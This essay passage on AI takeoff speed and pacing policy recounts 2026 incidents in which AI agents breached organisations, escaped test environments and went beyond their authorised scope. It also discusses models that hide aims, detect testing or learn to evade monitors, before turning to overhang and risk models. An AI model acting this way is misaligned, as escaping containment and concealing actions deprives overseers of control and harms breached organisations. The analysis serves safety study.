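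On 31 July, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its own Claude models had breached three organisations. A few days later, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during security tests. By late September, the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

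Similar failures at two rival companies suggest a shared cause, such as how the companies train agents to get results. But both companies had asked the agents to perform security tasks, so the incidents are weaker evidence about how they behave in ordinary work.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" in its account of 26 August. It promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter control of its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and more monitoring. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

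In mid-August the technology writer M. G. Siegler compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, added that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI by rule or agreement. The AI Futures Project quotes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. This is a smaller request than an immediate pause.

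In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. IBTimes UK quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If his forecast is right, taking a year to respond to the events of July would be too slow, because the more dangerous swarm would already be possible.

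Albergotti (2026), in *View*, argued that pacing had more to do with business strategy than with the technology, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest system may not be the best sales pitch. Even if that is true, the slowdown could still reduce risk. A commercial motive matters mainly because the company might drop the policy when its interests change.

At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They did not set dates until December, when they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

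Those standards would arrive more than six months after the July breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and a court ruling will take longer. These responses are quick for a government, but nearly all of them would come too late in a takeoff lasting a few months.

### Whether the responses removed the cause

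The July agents could do harm because they were willing to go outside their task to get a better result and had a way out of the test environment. The security measures OpenAI announced in August mainly make escape harder, without making the agents less inclined to try.

On 20 September, after the August pause and the new security measures, another OpenAI research model got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

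This was still an improvement on July, when OpenAI noticed unusual activity on the 19th, six days after the last recorded actions. The September incident was also much smaller. So OpenAI had become better at noticing and containing failures, but its models were still trying to get out.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) gives stronger evidence that the cause remained. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, the same kind of fault that the July agents showed. The warning also worked in this case, since OpenAI looked for the fault and held back a product because of it. By late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2. Outsiders cannot tell from the release whether OpenAI had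 removed the tendency or built better barriers around it.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws it had not known about. OpenAI fixed them, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. So a pause of less than two weeks led to real improvements, though again in containment.

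The same report describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic took its most substantial step later. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained a more capable system. Because the delay is partly meant to improve alignment, it targets the cause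 more directly than a stronger test environment does.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from work on the models' abilities to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted that visible danger would shift effort in this way. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

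A six-week pause may not slow AI progress much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (5 November 2026) reported one group's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, and progress stopped completely for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

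Rivals may not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. The article also reports his view that six weeks is a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei wants the law to slow everyone. He proposed that companies assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before release. The July breach is a good argument for this because it involved research models that OpenAI had not released. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

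Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, which would give people time to study the new model. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule with a wait of perhaps nine months.

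The length of the wait makes a large difference. If each model had to wait before starting work on the next, and building the next took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, a 90-day wait four, and a nine-month wait four in three years. A 14-day rule would therefore do little to lengthen a takeoff, although two weeks might be enough to discover an obvious fault. The AI Futures Project notes that such a rule slows progress most if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect it to slow them down little.

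The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the largest companies shape the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Dangers that give no warning

Investigators could reconstruct what the July agents did from the thousands of traces they left. A system preparing the treacherous turn that Bostrom described would try to avoid leaving such traces.

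When some AI systems hide harmful aims, fixing visible failures gives a misleading picture of safety. Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 10 misbehave openly, 10 hide harmful aims, and 80 are fine. Developers find and remove the 10 that misbehave. Incidents drop to zero, which looks like success, but 10 of the remaining 90 systems are dangerous. More time at the same level of capability would not reveal them unless researchers had a way to detect hidden aims.

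Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly note that new information can change the meaning of earlier signals. Five years of good behaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed if researchers discovered that the systems could tell when people were testing them.

Fixes can also teach a system to hide its faults, as in Christiano's factory story. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid behaviour that a monitor catches, and incidents fall from ten a month to one. The model may have lost nine-tenths of its tendency to misbehave, or it may have kept the tendency and learned to evade the monitor. The developer can't tell which from the count, and needs a check that played no part in the training. The AI Futures Project therefore considers it safer but more expensive not to train a model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers punish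 bad reasoning there, the model may stop writing it down.

Even an honest record of failures cannot measure the risk of an irreversible one. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the danger over a coming period, and that the government hold companies to a limit on it. The assessors would have to accurately estimate the risk of an event they had never seen, while companies pressed them for lower estimates.

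People may also get used to small failures. Reviewing 20,000 incidents for an hour each would take ten people a year, so reviewers would have to ignore most of them or leave them to AI. The public sees only some incidents. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported 27 cases. Each incident that ends without serious harm makes the next one seem more ordinary, even if it involves the first system that could take control.

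False alarms have a similar effect. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, fuelled speculation by repeating a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, though he also said he was 98 percent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. After a few episodes like this, officials may be slower to believe a true report.

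## What extra time can cost

During a gradual takeoff, people live for years alongside AI systems that are already dangerous. Some of the resulting risk comes from the slowness itself and would remain even if every government cooperated. The rest arises only when some developers slow down and others do not, or when an agreement to slow down collapses.

### Longer exposure

Suppose that at the start of takeoff, AI can already help a small group design a pathogen or shut down power grids. Strong protection, such as trustworthy superhuman systems that find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, arrives only at the end. Until then, misuse and accidents are a state hazard, so at the same monthly rate, a five-year takeoff carries ten times the cumulative hazard of a six-month one.

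The danger also depends on how many people can use the system. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so customers use them through the company, which can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw the model. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that publication permanently removes these controls, because users can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies.

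AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures how soon hacking ability becomes public through open-weight models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the results apply only to hacking.

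AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The time may be too short for slow organisations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a later open model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

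If abilities become public four to seven months after they first appear, one that appears at the start of a six-month takeoff becomes public near the end of the takeoff or after it. In a five-year takeoff, the public has that ability for more than four years before the takeoff ends. Most hacking would fall far short of extinction or a permanent loss of control, but more dangerous abilities could spread in the same way.

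Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

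A slower takeoff in itself means a longer period of exposure to risk. Coordination can lower the hazard rate during that period, for instance by keeping the most dangerous models closed, but it can't shorten the period. A pause in development doesn't recall models that people have already downloaded.

### More rivals at each level

In a long takeoff, more developers reach each dangerous level of capability before anyone has strong protection against it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

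In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) explains why a follower takes longer to catch up than the length of the leader's lead. In a simplified example, a follower is six months behind and gains 1 unit of capability a month, 0.8 from copying the leader and 0.2 from its own research, so the gap is 6 units. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. It gains only 0.6 units a month when the gap is 3 units, and little more than 0.2 just before it catches up. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months instead of six.

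That year shrinks if computing power keeps growing. In Gan's model, both countries pause, and each one's computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower has more computing power to close it. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's estimate, so it doesn't confirm that estimate.

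Open models trail closed ones by a similar margin. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at about three months. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking, but it used a different set of tests, so this doesn't show that the overall gap has widened.

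These figures may be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. Interconnects, a publication about AI, adds that the usual tests run models in simple setups, without the tools that companies train them to use. Still, even eight months would be a small part of a five-year takeoff.

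Abilities would spread during any long takeoff because competitors would have more time to copy them. A leader that slows down alone makes this worse by letting its followers catch up. Racing doesn't necessarily protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies' security can't withstand a determined government, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after those companies build it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the American companies with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels.

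### How pressure from behind wears down caution

A developer's lead limits how much time it can spend on safety without falling behind. If it is six months ahead and plans only one dangerous release, it can spend up to six months checking that system. If it plans 12 such releases, an extra two weeks on each uses up nearly the whole lead.

The leader can regain part of its lead between releases. In Gan's model, a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy, so the gap widens again when the leader returns to full speed. If the leader always moves more slowly than the follower can through its own research, the leader will eventually fall behind unless it finishes the takeoff first.

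Caution is also easy to give up in small amounts. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance that a release causes a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. The developer alone would bear the burden of the delay, while everyone would share the benefit of a reduction that looks tiny. If the developer skips the extra month at each of forty releases, the total risk is about 18 percent instead of 15.

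Even plans to reduce risk allow for this pressure. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting each company's risk, perhaps to 1 percent a month, but would loosen the limit if China sped up. It also considers a voluntary agreement in which companies lower their risk step by step. This would be very fragile, because if one company returned to racing, the others would probably follow.

This mechanism depends on developers having more time but not coordinating. If every developer has to spend another month on testing and can check that its rivals do too, none of them loses its position by being careful. Gan finds that if only the leader slows down late in takeoff, worldwide risk can rise, because the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

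### Compute overhang

An attempt to slow AI down could lead to a faster takeoff, because computing power that builds up unused during the delay, called a compute overhang, could make later progress abrupt.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose expects chip development to continue during a pause in AI training, because games and science use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would double four times during a ten-year pause, so developers could then buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money. If the pause ended all at once, they could immediately use it to train much more capable systems.

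AI companies also buy more chips every year, which makes the possible overhang larger. Under Gan's assumptions, a two-year pause would multiply a company's computing power by 16. In the model, research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so research would be four times as fast. Work that would have taken a year with the original chips would take three months.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a delay to cause a later rush. The limit behind the delay must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it, and AI must then be able to catch up to where it would have been without the delay. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn how to train large models by training smaller ones first, and the revenue from each generation helps pay for the next.

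The second condition also affects the leader's position. If developers can quickly make up lost progress after a pause, the pause creates an overhang, but the leader regains most of its lead. If they can only resume at the old pace, there is no overhang, but the leader's lead shrinks by the length of the pause. The two objections to pausing, the overhang and the lost lead, therefore can't both hold at full strength.

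*Against argument from overhang risk* (2023) argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, factories and researchers, so their supply would grow more slowly. An overhang also has to be used up quickly to do harm. If takeoff would have taken two years without a pause, and using up the overhang also takes two years, researchers get the same amount of time with powerful systems, plus the length of the pause.

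Readers of that essay replied that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, while companies would still buy chips to run existing models and software would keep improving. One reader estimated that a training run could be about 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause, because hardware and software would each be 64 times better and developers would spend eight times as much. But at the rate Belrose cites, hardware would become only 2.3 times better in three years.

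Historical evidence of overhangs is thin. According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, they are uncommon, and even land speed records show only a partial one that didn't last. A reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. It restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By that reader's count, the strength of the American aircraft carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Another reader pointed out that the country built those ships because it was at war, so it isn't clear that the treaty had been holding that growth back.

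An overhang arises when a limit on training ends abruptly after computing power has kept growing. A takeoff that is gradual because the research is hard doesn't create one, since developers use new chips as they arrive. Raising the limit in stages would reduce the problem, though Belrose doubts that governments would manage this carefully. The AI Futures Project worries about the same outcome if an international agreement leaves chips idle and then dissolves, so it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep the stored computing power from outlasting the agreement.

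### The case for an early start and a gradual takeoff

In 2023, OpenAI used the overhang argument to support starting takeoff early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared early and late starts, each followed by a fast or slow takeoff. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be safest. He expected an early start to make coordination easier and to make a slow takeoff more likely by leaving less of an overhang.

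Supporters of the argument accept that a late, slow takeoff would be even safer than an early, slow one, since people would have just as long during takeoff and longer to prepare. But they think a late takeoff would probably not be slow. In 2023, only a few companies, all of them Western, could build the most capable models, and most of these companies acknowledged the danger. Training also required so much computing power that it was hard to hide. Supporters expected each of these advantages to fade as more companies and countries caught up.

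The argument for hurrying also depends on the view, held by many writers on takeoff, that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. If hurrying starts takeoff 24 months sooner and makes it six months longer, it is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than four months beforehand.

Some of the premises have weakened since 2023. By 2026 Chinese competitors and open models were only months behind the leading developers, so an agreement among a few Western companies would no longer cover every developer that mattered. The supply of computing power also grows, so an early start cannot use it up. OpenAI itself signed deals in 2025 for computing power worth up to $1.5 trillion, and adding chips this quickly creates the conditions for a fast takeoff.

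People may also have little control over the speed of takeoff. If the technology mostly determines that speed, hurrying loses preparation time for no benefit. That time would matter for work that takes years however advanced AI is, such as training safety researchers, securing data centres and setting up regulators.

Belrose replies that safety researchers learn little without powerful systems to study. Before 2020, in Belrose's account, they had nothing resembling a general AI and produced mostly theory of little use. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models about as capable as GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well. This objection has weakened as AI has improved. During a pause in late 2026, researchers could still study agents that break out of test environments, a fault that developers don't know how to remove reliably.

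The AI Futures Project expects early restraint to add more time before takeoff than during it, which helps less if most of the danger lies late in takeoff. But early restraint would give governments practice at slowing AI before they had to do it under pressure.

The strength of OpenAI's argument therefore depends on whether coordination will get harder. If governments could keep a stable agreement for decades, a late start would not have to lead to a fast takeoff, and there would be little reason to hurry.

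### Small steps and scrutiny

People may find it easier to stop one obviously dangerous act than a long series of small ones. Physicists checked whether the first nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and whether the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could destroy the Earth. Each project had a definite starting moment, so the physicists knew what to check and when. They found no credible danger, and both projects went ahead.

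Climate change builds up from many decisions that are each too small to matter, and nobody has to approve it as a whole. The risk from a gradual AI takeoff might build up in the same way. If a government reviews only releases with at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, it will review one release with a 10 percent chance but not ten releases with a 1 percent chance each, although the ten together carry almost the same risk, 9.6 percent.

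People also stop checking systems that are usually right. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand, so occasional small errors could go unnoticed for a long time. After years of useful AI, officials might trust the next model just as much.

The analogies are too few to be strong evidence. They show that scientists will investigate a clear danger, but not that anyone would stop a powerful project if the answer were alarming or uncertain. The physicists could also rely on well-tested theory, which AI researchers don't have. And a fast takeoff may not have a visible threshold, because it could begin inside one company with a training run that looks ordinary to outsiders.

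Some technologies that improved gradually now face very strict rules. The AI Futures Project mentions that American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Aircraft became this safe over decades in which investigators could learn from each crash. People can learn from AI failures in the same way only while those failures are survivable.

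Small steps risk escaping review because they are small, however long takeoff lasts. A smooth six-month takeoff could consist of the same small steps as a five-year one, with a tenth of the time to examine each. Coordination between rivals doesn't solve this problem if they agree to review each release separately.

A limit on risk per month, like the one the AI Futures Project suggests, would cover the combined risk of small steps. It would still have to be stricter for a longer takeoff, because a company that ran a 1 percent risk every month for five years would have about a 45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

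## Models that weigh the gains of slowing against the costs

Slowing AI down exposes people to danger for longer, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce that danger. Several models include both effects.

### When to launch

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) models the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch and calculates when it should happen. While people wait, other catastrophes can occur at a constant background rate. Launching may also cause a catastrophe, but this risk falls as safety research advances. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch equals the background rate of catastrophe.

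Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, while the background hazard is 1 percent a year. The chance that people survive t years of waiting and then launch safely is

e^(−0.01t) × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.2t))

The overall chance of success is 50 percent for an immediate launch and 58 percent after one year. Waiting continues to raise it for about 12 years, to about 85 percent. By then the launch risk is just under 5 percent, and the chance of a safe launch is growing by only 1 percent a year.

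The best wait before launch depends heavily on the background hazard. At 0.1 percent a year it is about 23 years, and at 5 percent a year it is less than five. During a takeoff, the AI systems already in use add to this hazard. If they add 2 percent a month, the best choice is to launch at once, because the chance of a safe launch initially grows by only 20 percent a year, while the hazard is 24 percent a year.

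### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies the same trade-off but counts different losses. He asks what would be best for people alive today, judged mainly by their life expectancy. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting means more deaths even if no catastrophe ever happens.

In his simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, people would have about 1,400 years left. An immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

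He then lets safety research reduce the launch risk over time. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial launch risk, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the current death rate (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400 a year). Binder's condition gives the same formula with the background hazard in place of both m₀ and m₀ − m₁. The table applies both formulas to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent.

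| Rate at which launch risk falls | Wait under Binder's condition, 1 percent background hazard | Wait under Bostrom's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 20 years | none |
| 10 percent a year | 17 years | 9.5 years |
| 20 percent a year | 12 years | 7.7 years |
| 100 percent a year | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

The optimal waits in Bostrom's model are shorter because ordinary death is a bigger yearly loss than a 1 percent chance of extinction. They are longest when safety research makes moderate progress, since very slow progress adds too little safety to justify the deaths during the wait, and very fast progress delivers most of the benefit early.

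Bostrom then refines his model and finds that caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens it, and giving priority to the sick and the old shortens it. In most cases he still finds that the best delay is at most a few years.

Bostrom's most important refinement is to split the wait into the time before a full system exists and a pause between building it and deploying it. Researchers can study only weaker systems before the full one exists, but once they have it, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift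 to harbor, slow to berth". Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach it.

In another version, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth, and riskier systems fail more often. People then do better by launching soon after a run of passes and waiting after failures than by fixing any launch date in advance. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

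Much of this depends on counting only people now alive. By that measure, a world whose present inhabitants die of old age and leave descendants is no better than one in which they live just as long and leave none. Someone who cares about future generations would see extinction as far worse than everyone now alive dying at the usual age, and would accept a longer wait. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, but his 2003 paper on delayed technology showed that, when future people count, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

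Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Unlike a surgical patient, a developer who launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including people who would refuse. Bostrom accepts that a healthy young person should generally want a later launch than someone who is dying.

Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, is largely about the numbers. His formula would also support the ban if the launch risk were 99 percent and never fell, because launching would then give people an expected 14 years of life, while never launching would give them 40.

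He also doesn't claim that his results justify any particular policy. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary pause could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. With a lead of a few months, the pause would be shorter than many of those his model favours.

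### The AI Futures Project's numbers

The risk of catastrophe is spread across the months of a takeoff rather than concentrated at a single launch date. The AI Futures Project estimated this risk in a worked example, using its forecasters' judgment rather than measurements. At full speed, the takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, and the leading country would still stay ahead of its closest rival.

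The project lists four ways to pace the leading companies:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable systems, during which all computing power serves customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for other uses, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making AI more capable.
- A delay of perhaps nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research.
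- A cap on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, such as 1 percent a month.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned these judgments and proposals into a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability, F, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

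Here h is the state hazard at each level, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan assumes the step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1), so slowing down raises only the state hazard. Slowing down also gives S time to grow, which reduces both hazards.

To estimate how quickly S grows, Gan treats the 40 percent example as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff. The AI Futures Project's guess that this pause reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent is right only if a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which halves it about every eight months. Because extra effort brings diminishing returns, putting all of a company's computing power into safety research, instead of the usual 5 percent, makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

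### Why the hazard comes at the end

In this model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes from the upper half of the capability scale. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI does AI research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Together these make progress 28 times as fast by the end, so the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

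The hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month. On these assumptions, the hazard still spikes briefly at the end of a takeoff that outsiders would call gradual for its first year. The spike follows from the assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that the real hazard would have this shape.

### What slowing buys, and when it backfires

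Gan calculates the value of one extra month of delay as the hazard it removes minus the hazard it adds:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard during the month of waiting. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause lowers H by about 0.117. Late in takeoff, most of the hazard has passed and the systems in use are dangerous to keep running, so after about month 16, a pause with ordinary safety research raises the total risk.

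Slowing also raises risk if safety research provides no protection. In that case, minimum shares that stretch the takeoff to 30 months raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A long delay on research models raises it by about 17 points, because the delay adds time when systems are most dangerous.

A one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points in the same case. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This compute overhang helps in the model only because Gan assumes that the step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing made each step more dangerous (ζ above 1), the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit.

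The next table compares the proposals when the longest delay each causes to any milestone is one year. It includes two variations that Gan adds. The last column assumes that safety research is half as productive, with the danger rescaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

| Rule | Risk, safety research as in the AI Futures example | Risk, safety research half as productive |
|---|---|---|
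| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% | 40% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46% | 60% |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 63% | 67% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | 96% |
| Delay on models used for AI research | 68% | 81% |

Most of the difference comes from what companies do with the time. A pause that moves computing power into safety research leaves less than a third as much risk as one that uses all of it to serve customers. More safety research without any delay also does better than a pause spent serving customers.

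The cap does badly because it slows a company mainly at the end, and a lower hazard rate that lasts many more months can add up to more total risk. In the ten versions of the model that Gan tried, the cap's effect ranged from a 24-point rise in risk to a 74-point fall.

### Learning first

Gan also asks whether a government could promise both to cap monthly hazard and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about 12 months to catch up. The cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the last system's state hazard would be 57 times the combined cap, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. This would take at least 17 of the 30 months available if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the 40 percent example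 implies, no rule can keep both promises.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" can keep both when productivity is at least 0.69 times that value. For the first year, a company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not make its AI more capable. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of it instead of half. The company puts the rest into safety research until takeoff ends.

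This leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, and 2 percent if it is as productive as in the example. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the service over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as in the example, it could choose a shorter learning phase of 7.5 months. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of the value, and the risk would be 8 percent.

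### Are late months worth more than early ones?

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing is more valuable late in takeoff, because systems are then both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Bostrom's two-phase model supports the same conclusion. Gan's main case instead supports slowing early, because knowledge gained at the start protects people at every later level.

This result holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless for stronger systems, the best start for a year-long pause moves only to month two. If both are true, the best start is month nine, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

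The cap on monthly risk, which adds its delay late, is more sensitive to the productivity of safety research. If that research becomes three times as productive, the cap leaves a risk of about 10 percent, slightly below the 12 percent under minimum shares. In a separate version, safety research starts at its usual productivity and gets faster as computing power grows, and the cap leaves a risk of about 1 percent, compared with 4 percent under minimum shares. In both versions the cap goes from one of the worst rules to the best, because a month of safety research reduces risk more late in takeoff.

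Gan's main case also assumes that all danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, for example because an AI that people still control helps align its successors. Knowledge gained just before that point can therefore reduce almost no further risk. If the state hazard continues afterwards, the cap lowers the risk by 52 points instead of about 10, although minimum shares still do better. Whether late delay is preferable therefore depends on whether safety research improves with AI and whether danger continues after takeoff. Early delay is preferable only if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which Yudkowsky disputes in his argument about the first critical try.

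### Racing against a common rule

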